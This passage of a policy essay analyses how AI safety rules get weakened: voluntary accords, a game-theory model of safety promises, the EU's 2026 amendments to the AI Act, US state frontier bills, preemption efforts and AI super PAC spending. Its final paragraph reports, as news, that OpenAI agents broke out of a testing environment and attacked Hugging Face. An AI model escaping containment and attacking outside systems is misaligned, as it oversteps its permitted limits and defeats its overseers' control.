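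The accord could help or hinder later rules. On Wildeford's reasoning, six leading developers have now made it easier for a plaintiff to argue that a careful company hires an outside auditor. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". But Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose, and companies can use a voluntary programme to argue that a law is unnecessary. An earlier voluntary arrangement gives outsiders even less to rely on. In August 2026 the government and the companies met over its review of frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules were not public, so voters could not hold anyone to them.

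### Voluntary promises with a penalty

Voluntary commitments can be enforced. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a scheme in which developers choose whether to promise safe conduct but face a penalty if they break that promise.

In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs money and is slower, but an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the formulas give three ranges of risk. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above 78%, each developer does better by being safe. In between, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but each has an incentive to develop unsafely.

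A blanket penalty on unsafe development can solve the problem in the middle range. If it is easy to impose and effective, however, it also suppresses risk-taking below 33%, where the group would benefit from it. A regulator could avoid this by applying the penalty only where the risk is high enough, but it may not know the risk of a new technology until people are already using it.

Under the voluntary scheme, a promise takes effect only if both developers make it. If one then cheats, either the other developer slows it down, at some sacrifice to itself, or an outside institution does. A developer that openly declines to promise is not punished. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. At low risk, most ended up declining to promise and racing. In the lower part of the middle range, most promised, kept their word and punished cheats.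 At high risk, they developed safely without needing a promise.

The scheme works in the middle range because developers that are willing to promise safety will race if another developer refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. Anthropic's remaining promises are similarly conditional but lack the scheme's penalty. The penalty is important because Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when punishing them harmed the punisher too much. Their result therefore supports voluntarily entering a binding agreement, which is very different from the White House accord.

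In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the claim that risk-taking is good for the group when the chance of disaster is below 33% refers to developers' earnings. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, by the same arithmetic risk-taking would be worthwhile only below about 3%. The model also assumes that developers notice cheating and that no one lobbies the institution that punishes it. The main version has two developers at a time in a short race, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more.

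### Fear of foreign competitors

Domestic devices make a rule harder to weaken, but they do not change what a government hopes to gain by weakening it, and that gain looks larger when a foreign rival is close behind. A two-thirds vote requirement offers little protection if two thirds of the legislature believe the rule will make their country lose the race. Treaty supporters say this is why the rival has to be bound as well.

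Anthropic's change is some evidence for them. The prospect of pausing while others went ahead was enough to prompt it, even though the company wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". But this was a private promise without a penalty, and Anthropic was concerned about other developers in general, including American ones. A national law could bind all American developers at once, which would deal with much of the problem without a treaty and leave only the competition from foreign developers.

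How much that part matters depends on the rule. A country can apply testing and reporting duties to everyone who sells in its market, as the European Union does when it threatens American companies with fines. Its own developers are then at no disadvantage at home, though they may be abroad. A limit on training is different, because a foreign developer can still train a larger model in its own country and supply it to its own government, whatever the first country allows on its market. Conditional promises like those in Han's model have the same problem. They bind only those who sign, and getting a Chinese and an American developer to accept penalties from the same institution would require much of what a treaty requires.

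The two views would therefore lead to different predictions about a government that had limited AI training by its own developers through a law with strong domestic protection against repeal, if a foreign rival with no such limit then caught up. If the government kept the limit, a treaty would be less necessary than its supporters think.

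## The European Union: who can undo a shared law?

No government has yet limited AI training by law and then seen a foreign rival catch up, so nobody knows how long such a law would last. The European Union's AI Act is closer to a treaty than a national law is, because it binds 27 governments and none of them can change it alone. The Union's members and its Parliament amended it together in July 2026, two years after adopting it.

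A shared rule can therefore weaken in two ways. One government can relax it for its own companies while the others keep it (a separate retreat), or the governments can agree to relax it for everybody (a joint retreat).

### How the Act binds a government

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a national parliament has no law of its own to repeal. If it passed a conflicting law, the country's courts would have to disregard it, and the Commission could take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. A country could leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020, but its AI companies might gain little. The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who sells AI systems or general-purpose models in the Union, wherever the seller is based.

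Changing the law jointly is much easier. The Commission has to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council have to accept it. In the Council, 15 of the 27 governments are enough if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Up to 12 governments can therefore oppose a weaker rule and still be bound by it. They cannot easily keep the stricter version at home, because the Act sets common rules for the whole market. It allows few exceptions, such as national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A treaty that required every party's consent to amendments, as the MIRI draft does, would be harder to weaken this way.

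### Eight months from proposal to law

The EU had officially sought lighter regulation for a year before the Commission turned to the AI Act. In November 2024, European leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of amendments to existing laws. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, these covered areas including farming, chemicals, defence and cars.

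In late October 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission was not considering a pause in the AI Act. On 19 November, the Commission proposed one in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal tied the start of the duties for high-risk uses to the arrival of technical standards, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, but they could no longer count on more time if the standards were late again.

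Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026 but failed to reach one because they disagreed about which regulated products the Act should cover. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. The Parliament voted for the text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments took eight months, whereas the original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

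The start date of 2 August gave some bargaining power to those who wanted to keep the rules. The high-risk duties would have begun then if the talks had failed, so the supporters of delay needed an agreement. An expiry clause like the one in the American draft of June 2026 gives that advantage to a rule's opponents.

| Rule | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and border control | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
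| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Removed from direct coverage |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level | Employers take measures to support it | Weakened |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Delayed 4 months |
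| Registration of systems in sensitive fields that their makers consider low-risk | Required | Required, with less information | Kept, simplified |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Added |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Same | Kept |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | From 2 August 2026 | Same | Kept |

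The delay will have effects long after 2027. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The European Union clarified in the amendments that selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch products that can stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

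Nearly all the weakening of the EU's AI law fell on duties that had not yet begun, presumably because it is easier to postpone a rule that companies have not yet paid to obey. But lawmakers also softened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the amended law, describes this change, so its claim that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force is not quite right.

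### An exemption for one country

The case of German machine makers shows how a shared law can limit what one government gets. The Brussels Times attributes the last delay in the talks to Chancellor Friedrich Merz's attempt to exempt German industry. He could have asked his own parliament for an exemption from a national law, but for an exemption from the AI Act he had to win over other governments and the European Parliament. The Greens in that Parliament say that negotiators blocked his wider demands.

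German industry still got part of what it wanted, but the new treatment of machinery applies in all 27 countries, so its competitors got the same. The exemption is partial, because the Commission has to write AI safety requirements into the machinery law and keep protection at a level consistent with the AI Act. Whether machines end up under weaker rules depends on those requirements.

Governments could also retreat alone, and less visibly, by delaying enforcement. The Act leaves much of the enforcement of its high-risk rules to national authorities, which each government had to name by August 2025. Many were late. A country without a working authority had in practice relaxed the rules for its own companies, on purpose or not, and the shared law did not prevent this. Each delay may have been harmless on its own, but the missing authorities then became one of the official reasons for postponing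 the high-risk rules across the EU.

The Act also removed one argument for rollback, since a French company can no longer complain that a German competitor has lighter rules. But according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers agree to dilute AI rules, delay implementation* (2026), the changes followed complaints from businesses that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. An agreement among 27 EU countries could not resolve that complaint, because the rivals' countries were not parties to it. A wider agreement might, although companies would still prefer to avoid the cost of complying.

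### The duties on frontier models

The Act's duties on developers of the top general-purpose models, the part most relevant to frontier safety, survived unchanged. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers that break these rules. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This result fits poorly with the simplest theory of lobbying, because lawmakers kept the duties that fall on a handful of rich AI developers and weakened rules that affect thousands of businesses. One possible reason is that those businesses include European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose own governments take their complaints seriously. Another is that the developers had already obtained some of what they wanted in a less visible place.

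The code of practice is a voluntary document that spells out how a developer can meet the EU AI Act's broad duties. Independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with these experts. The first draft, from November 2024, would have required developers of the top models to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of further risks for them to consider. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

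Companies had asked for a code that stayed within the text of the Act, and Google and Meta complained that the drafts went further. Google signed the final version but warned that it might slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it objected more to the chapters on transparency and copyright. The final code requires outside experts to evaluate the top models, but developers can skip this if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

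Shortening the list of compulsory risks was a concession to companies, but it barely affected coverage of the catastrophic harms that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent. The exceptions for outside evaluation may matter more, because a developer can influence whether it qualifies for them.

In 2026, lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. The Commission can now only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The official reason is that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Developers can still follow an adequate code to show that they comply, but formal approval might have given the code more weight against a company that had not signed.

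A revision of the code could weaken the rules on frontier models without any vote in Parliament. The Act would still require developers to reduce systemic risks, but they could follow the revised code while doing less. Weak enforcement could also undermine the rules. Only the Commission enforces the duties on models, so no single government can go easy on its own developer, but a cautious Commission would go easy on every developer at once. The AI Office, which does this work, is legally part of the Commission and not an independent regulator.

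The amendments did strengthen the AI Office in a related area. It is now the main supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot built by the company that trained its model. It can enter such a company's premises, demand access to the system and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The law also provides for the office to have adequate resources, but the annual budget sets the amount.

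### Requests and results

One way to test whether the companies' lobbying caused the retreat is to compare their requests with the adopted text. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares them with the Commission's proposal. Both groups campaign against corporate influence and oppose the changes. They quote lobbying papers, so readers can check the quotations, but they published in January, before the Parliament and the Council had altered the text.

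The table adds the final law. CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI are associations that represent large technology companies.

| Request | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | CCIA, DigitalEurope | Start tied to standards, with latest dates | Fixed dates, whether or not standards are ready |
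| Pause the Act's implementation and enforcement | Meta | Delay for part of the Act | Delay for part of the Act |
| End registration for systems that their makers consider low-risk | Dot Europe; DigitalEurope wanted to end all registration | Granted | Refused, but with a shorter form |
| Allow sensitive personal data for finding bias in all AI systems | Google, ITI | Granted where "necessary" | Granted where "strictly necessary" |

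The Commission's proposal gave companies more of what they wanted than the final law did. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored registration and narrowed the permission to use sensitive data. They also shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content and added the ban on sexual images, which none of the quoted companies had requested.

A serious weakness of this method is that a match between a company's request and a law doesn't show that the request influenced the law. Technology companies would probably have asked for a delay even if the standards had been on time, so their requests are little evidence of why the Commission agreed. Most of the quoted requests were also replies to the Commission's own consultation on simplifying digital law. The Commission had therefore already decided to simplify something when it received them,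 although the campaign for a delay had begun much earlier.

Counting matches between industry requests and changes in the law can mislead too. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) points out that seven of the eight changes in the campaigners' study closely follow industry positions. The eight changes come from the whole digital package, including data protection law, and only three concern the AI Act. With hundreds of pages of lobbying papers to search, a researcher can find a company that asked for almost any change. A fairer count would include every request, even the failed ones, and every change in the law, including the new bans and the AI Office's new powers.

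### What the lobbying figures can show

The same two groups calculate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, in which companies declare their own spending. Ten companies and associations account for €49 million of the total, Euronews reports. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) gives the groups' count of meetings in the first half of 2025 as 146 with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament. That is about three per working day, and AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

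But the money covers lobbying on all digital law, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went on the AI Act. Other industries also spent more. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, citing a 2026 study by the campaigners, reports that the largest technology companies spent nearly 60% more than in 2020. Energy companies increased their spending by 63%, and the chemical and food industries by 61%. Spending on this scale buys access and keeps a demand in front of officials for years. The figures do not show which officials changed their minds, and the same companies failed to get the whole Act paused.

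### Other explanations

The official explanation is that the standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission warned in its proposal that these delays could raise costs for businesses and public bodies. A maker of medical software, for example, would have had to prove that it met a requirement before anyone had decided how to measure compliance. The Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new timetable would put standards and other tools in place before the duties began.

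The pattern of changes supports this explanation. Lawmakers postponed the duties that depend on late standards and kept the duties on general-purpose models, for which a code already existed, unchanged. If large AI developers had been able to dictate the result, one would expect the opposite. Still, companies supply many of the experts who write standards, so the lateness is not entirely independent of industry. Late standards also cannot explain why lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act or softened the duty on staff knowledge.

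The wider drive for competitiveness better explains those changes. The Council linked the amendments to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and presented lower administrative costs as a benefit in itself. It also presented the ban on sexual images as proof that progress can be compatible with basic rights. Businesses in general had pressed for the programme, but technology companies alone cannot have produced all of it, since similar packages covered farming and chemicals.

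Pressure from German industry is the most convincing explanation for the machinery change, which the Cyprus Mail describes as a concession to businesses. The Trump administration had also pressed the EU over its digital rules, but the timing alone does not show how much that influenced the change.

These causes probably worked together. Every government had a respectable reason to postpone because the standards were late, the simplification programme provided a bill to do it in, and companies had prepared their requests by the time the Commission asked for suggestions. On this evidence, lobbying probably affected the details of the proposal more than it affected the decision to delay. But if nobody had been pressing the Commission to wait, it might have responded to the late standards with temporary guidance instead.

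### How to tell the causes apart

Internal drafts would be the best evidence of how much lobbying mattered. Lobbying would look less important if Commission officials had drafted the delay and the wider use of sensitive data before companies asked for them, and more important if a Commission draft repeated unusual wording from an earlier company paper. Records of how particular governments and members of the Parliament changed their positions after meeting lobbyists would also help, especially if compared with records for similar politicians who had no such meetings.

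Researchers could also compare the ten simplification packages. If lawmakers postponed duties as often when every standard was ready as when some were late, late standards were more of an excuse than a cause. Within the AI Act, researchers could look at requests that fit one explanation but not the other. Late standards justify a delay until they arrive, but not a permanent exemption.

A more direct test will come in 2027. If the standards are finished and the national authorities are working by then, the Commission's reason for delay will be gone, and a second postponement would be strong evidence that the first was not only about readiness. If the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 as planned, the Commission's explanation will be much more credible.

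## The United States: does lobbying money decide AI rules?

Companies that wanted to change the EU's AI Act had to win over a majority of governments and the European Parliament. In the United States, frontier safety laws are state laws, so companies can fight each one separately or ask Congress to override them all. Since 2024 they have done both. In 2026, two political networks funded mostly by technology money also spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections for Congress.

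### What five states proposed and what survived

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House. But after amendments it had asked for, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill.

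Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, ignored how people used them, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Sara Hooker has criticized computation thresholds on similar grounds, so lobbying is not the only possible explanation for the veto.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for recommendations, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism, or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

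New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite it. She signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, whereas California usually gives them 15 days.

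Colorado is the only one of the five states that weakened an existing law, and that law was not a frontier safety rule. Its 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide matters such as hiring, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed misgivings when he signed it, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the act. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices, and the privacy group EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have led legislators to act sooner, but Polis had wanted changes for two years.

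In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026, HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February the Republican White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". After the letter, the bill died in the Senate despite the unanimous support of a House committee, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes instead that Fiefia withdrew it. Four months after the letter, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

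The White House letter to Utah did not stop Illinois lawmakers from passing SB 315 three months later. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. SB 315 became the third state law on frontier AI.

California and New York kept duties to disclose but dropped duties that could stop a release. Companies have more to fear from the second kind, so this pattern fits the lobbying explanation. It also fits a governor's reluctance to let a court decide what counts as an unreasonable risk when the available tests can't settle it. Election spending by AI groups cannot explain Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, because the first large group of this kind did not exist until August 2025. If money influenced him, it did so through ordinary lobbying and contributions.

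All this weakening happened while the frontier bills were being negotiated. The three frontier laws remained law in December 2026, although New York's had not taken effect, and the main threat to them came from the federal government.

### Preemption as a route to rollback

Companies want federal preemption partly because complying with many different state laws takes time and lawyers, a reason unrelated to safety. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade association, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

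Preemption is clearly a rollback if Congress bans state rules without replacing them. It is harder to classify if a federal rule takes their place. The federal rule may be stricter than any state's, but once state laws are gone, lobbyists can concentrate on the federal government, and a later Congress or a lenient agency can weaken the only rule left.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state laws | Result |
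|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Block state AI laws for 10 years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Second attempt in Congress | Block enforcement | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law passed |
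| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Block laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal rules | Opened for comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Block new state duties on three subjects | Still in the House |
| November 2026 | Redraft of the FRONTIER Act | Override only weaker state laws | Outline published |

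The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium is the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that the industry gets what it wants. The moratorium needed only a simple majority because it was in a budget bill, which is exempt from the 60-vote rule. But the margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. Republicans tried again that November and failed (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). NOTUS attributes the two defeats to opposition from members of both parties.

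President Trump then tried to bypass Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. California had the most to lose, because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right, but a state that expects a lawsuit and a loss of federal money may drop a law without waiting for a judge to rule, as Colorado may have done in part.

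### The FRONTIER Act from ceiling to floor

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

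The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to challenge state measures in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed, but thought the preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

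In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose narrower clause blocked new state duties only on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In exchange, the bill went further than any state law. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend, for 90 days at a time, a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. This would have restored at the federal level something close to what California and New York had dropped.

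But the bill also contained ways to weaken it without a vote in Congress. A Commerce Department official could raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. The official is supposed to set them to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but a sympathetic appointee could interpret that narrowly. Outside assessors would also find a model acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer that promised large enough benefits could justify a great deal of risk. With state frontier laws displaced, there would be no state rules to fall back on if an administration used this flexibility generously.

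Trahan's outline of 19 November removes much of that danger. It would make the federal rule a floor, so a lenient administration could not lower protection in states with strict laws. The outline does not specify how to decide which of two laws is more protective when, for instance, one has tougher fines and the other a shorter deadline.

The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

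The bill had made little formal progress by then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had gone no further by early September. Three months later, Trahan was still rewriting it. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House by a wide margin and the Senate by 56 to 44, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto it. At a debate on preemption on 1 December, none of the three speakers (Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president Matt Schruers) predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

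The 60-vote rule also protects state laws. An industry that wants Congress to override them needs 60 votes, just as campaigners for a strict federal rule do. As long as neither side has 60 votes, the state laws stay, and companies have to keep fighting new bills one state at a time.

### Industry money on both sides

Much of the election spending went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its main backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Each group supports candidates from both parties.

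The table uses the post-election count in NDTV Profit, which combines primaries and general elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Public First reported its figure itself. Other published totals are lower because they include less. For example, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that counts only spending for or against House and Senate candidates.

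Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for the US House in 2026. The two networks together spent about a fifth of their money on his Democratic primary. He lost narrowly in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centres, and one commentator cited by Encode thinks he could be worse for the industry. Leading the Future had defeated the sponsor of a frontier AI law but had not replaced him with an opponent of such laws.

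The industry was divided. In February, Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to Public First, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the money from being spent on elections. That condition covers only the gift itself, and the non-profit can still use the gift to press for legislation. Anthropic may believe in the rules, or it may expect them to burden its rivals more. Its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause was that competitors were free to go ahead, and a law would bind them too.

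The two networks are also closer in their positions than their contest suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, and they disagree most about preemption, or whether federal law should displace state laws. In September 2026, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This does not place OpenAI firmly on either side of that dispute, because such rules could be strict or mild and could displace state laws or leave them in force.

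### What wins and losses can show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, and Public First's won 59%. These rates are almost no evidence of whose money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Sledge calculated from federal records that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

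Close races are slightly better evidence, and the industry did badly in them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. This evidence is also weak, because Republicans lost all over the country that night and some of these candidates might have lost by more without the help. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare their results with those of similar candidates in similar districts who received no such money.

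Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee a vote for light AI rules. In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised a congressional candidate as a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Voters who liked the advertisement were therefore not endorsing a position on AI. The candidate will know who paid, but may not feel bound to support the funders' position. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

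Donors may care less about who wins than about what other politicians learn from the fight. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the industry, told WIRED that the super PAC wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of sponsoring AI safety laws, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This could be a very efficient way to spend money, since an $8 million campaign against one legislator may worry hundreds of others. If it works, there will be no record of the bills that legislators were afraid to write.

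Some evidence suggests that deterrence partly failed. After Bores came under attack, 203 state lawmakers still signed the letter against preemption in June. In November, more than two dozen members of the House joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Public First had also shown that a legislator who faces $8 million in attacks may receive nearly twice as much in support, which weakens the threat. But people willing to sign a letter or join a caucus are not a fair sample of those who might have sponsored a law. A better test would compare state legislators planning to run for Congress with colleagues who had no such plans, to see whether the first group became less likely to sponsor frontier bills after the campaign against Bores began.

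The attack on Bores also affected the donors. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI's employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October that the AI money going into politics was plainly failing. Leading the Future still had about $20 million after the election and says it will spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

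Even a lobby that loses elections can obstruct a law. A federal bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded campaigners after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The result of this influence would be a weaker clause or a bill that never reaches a vote, and would be hard to trace to any particular donation.

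### When the next election favours stricter rules

Politicians in 2026 had reason to fear voters as well as a super PAC. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but the issue did not seem to matter much to them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that another survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. In an NBC exit poll at the November election, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

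These answers show less support for frontier safety rules than they seem to. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their possible effects on the neighbourhood. Voters also worried about jobs and the wealth of technology executives. A politician could satisfy many of them by blocking a data centre without supporting safety tests. Still, two candidates who had written AI laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help. They were Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 act.

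Some Republicans also changed their minds in response to events. Bullock sees a remarkable shift in the White House after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at cyberattacks. Until then, the administration had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security while trying to override state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in September he announced the White House accord. Companies were free to refuse both, so the shift did not bring binding rules.

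In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. In a statement that Rep. Trahan's office published with the FRONTIER Act, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited a breakout "just this week" as a reason for the bill. The sponsors had been working on the text for months, so the incident did not cause the bill, but it gave a Republican a reason to defend it that did not depend on trusting regulators.

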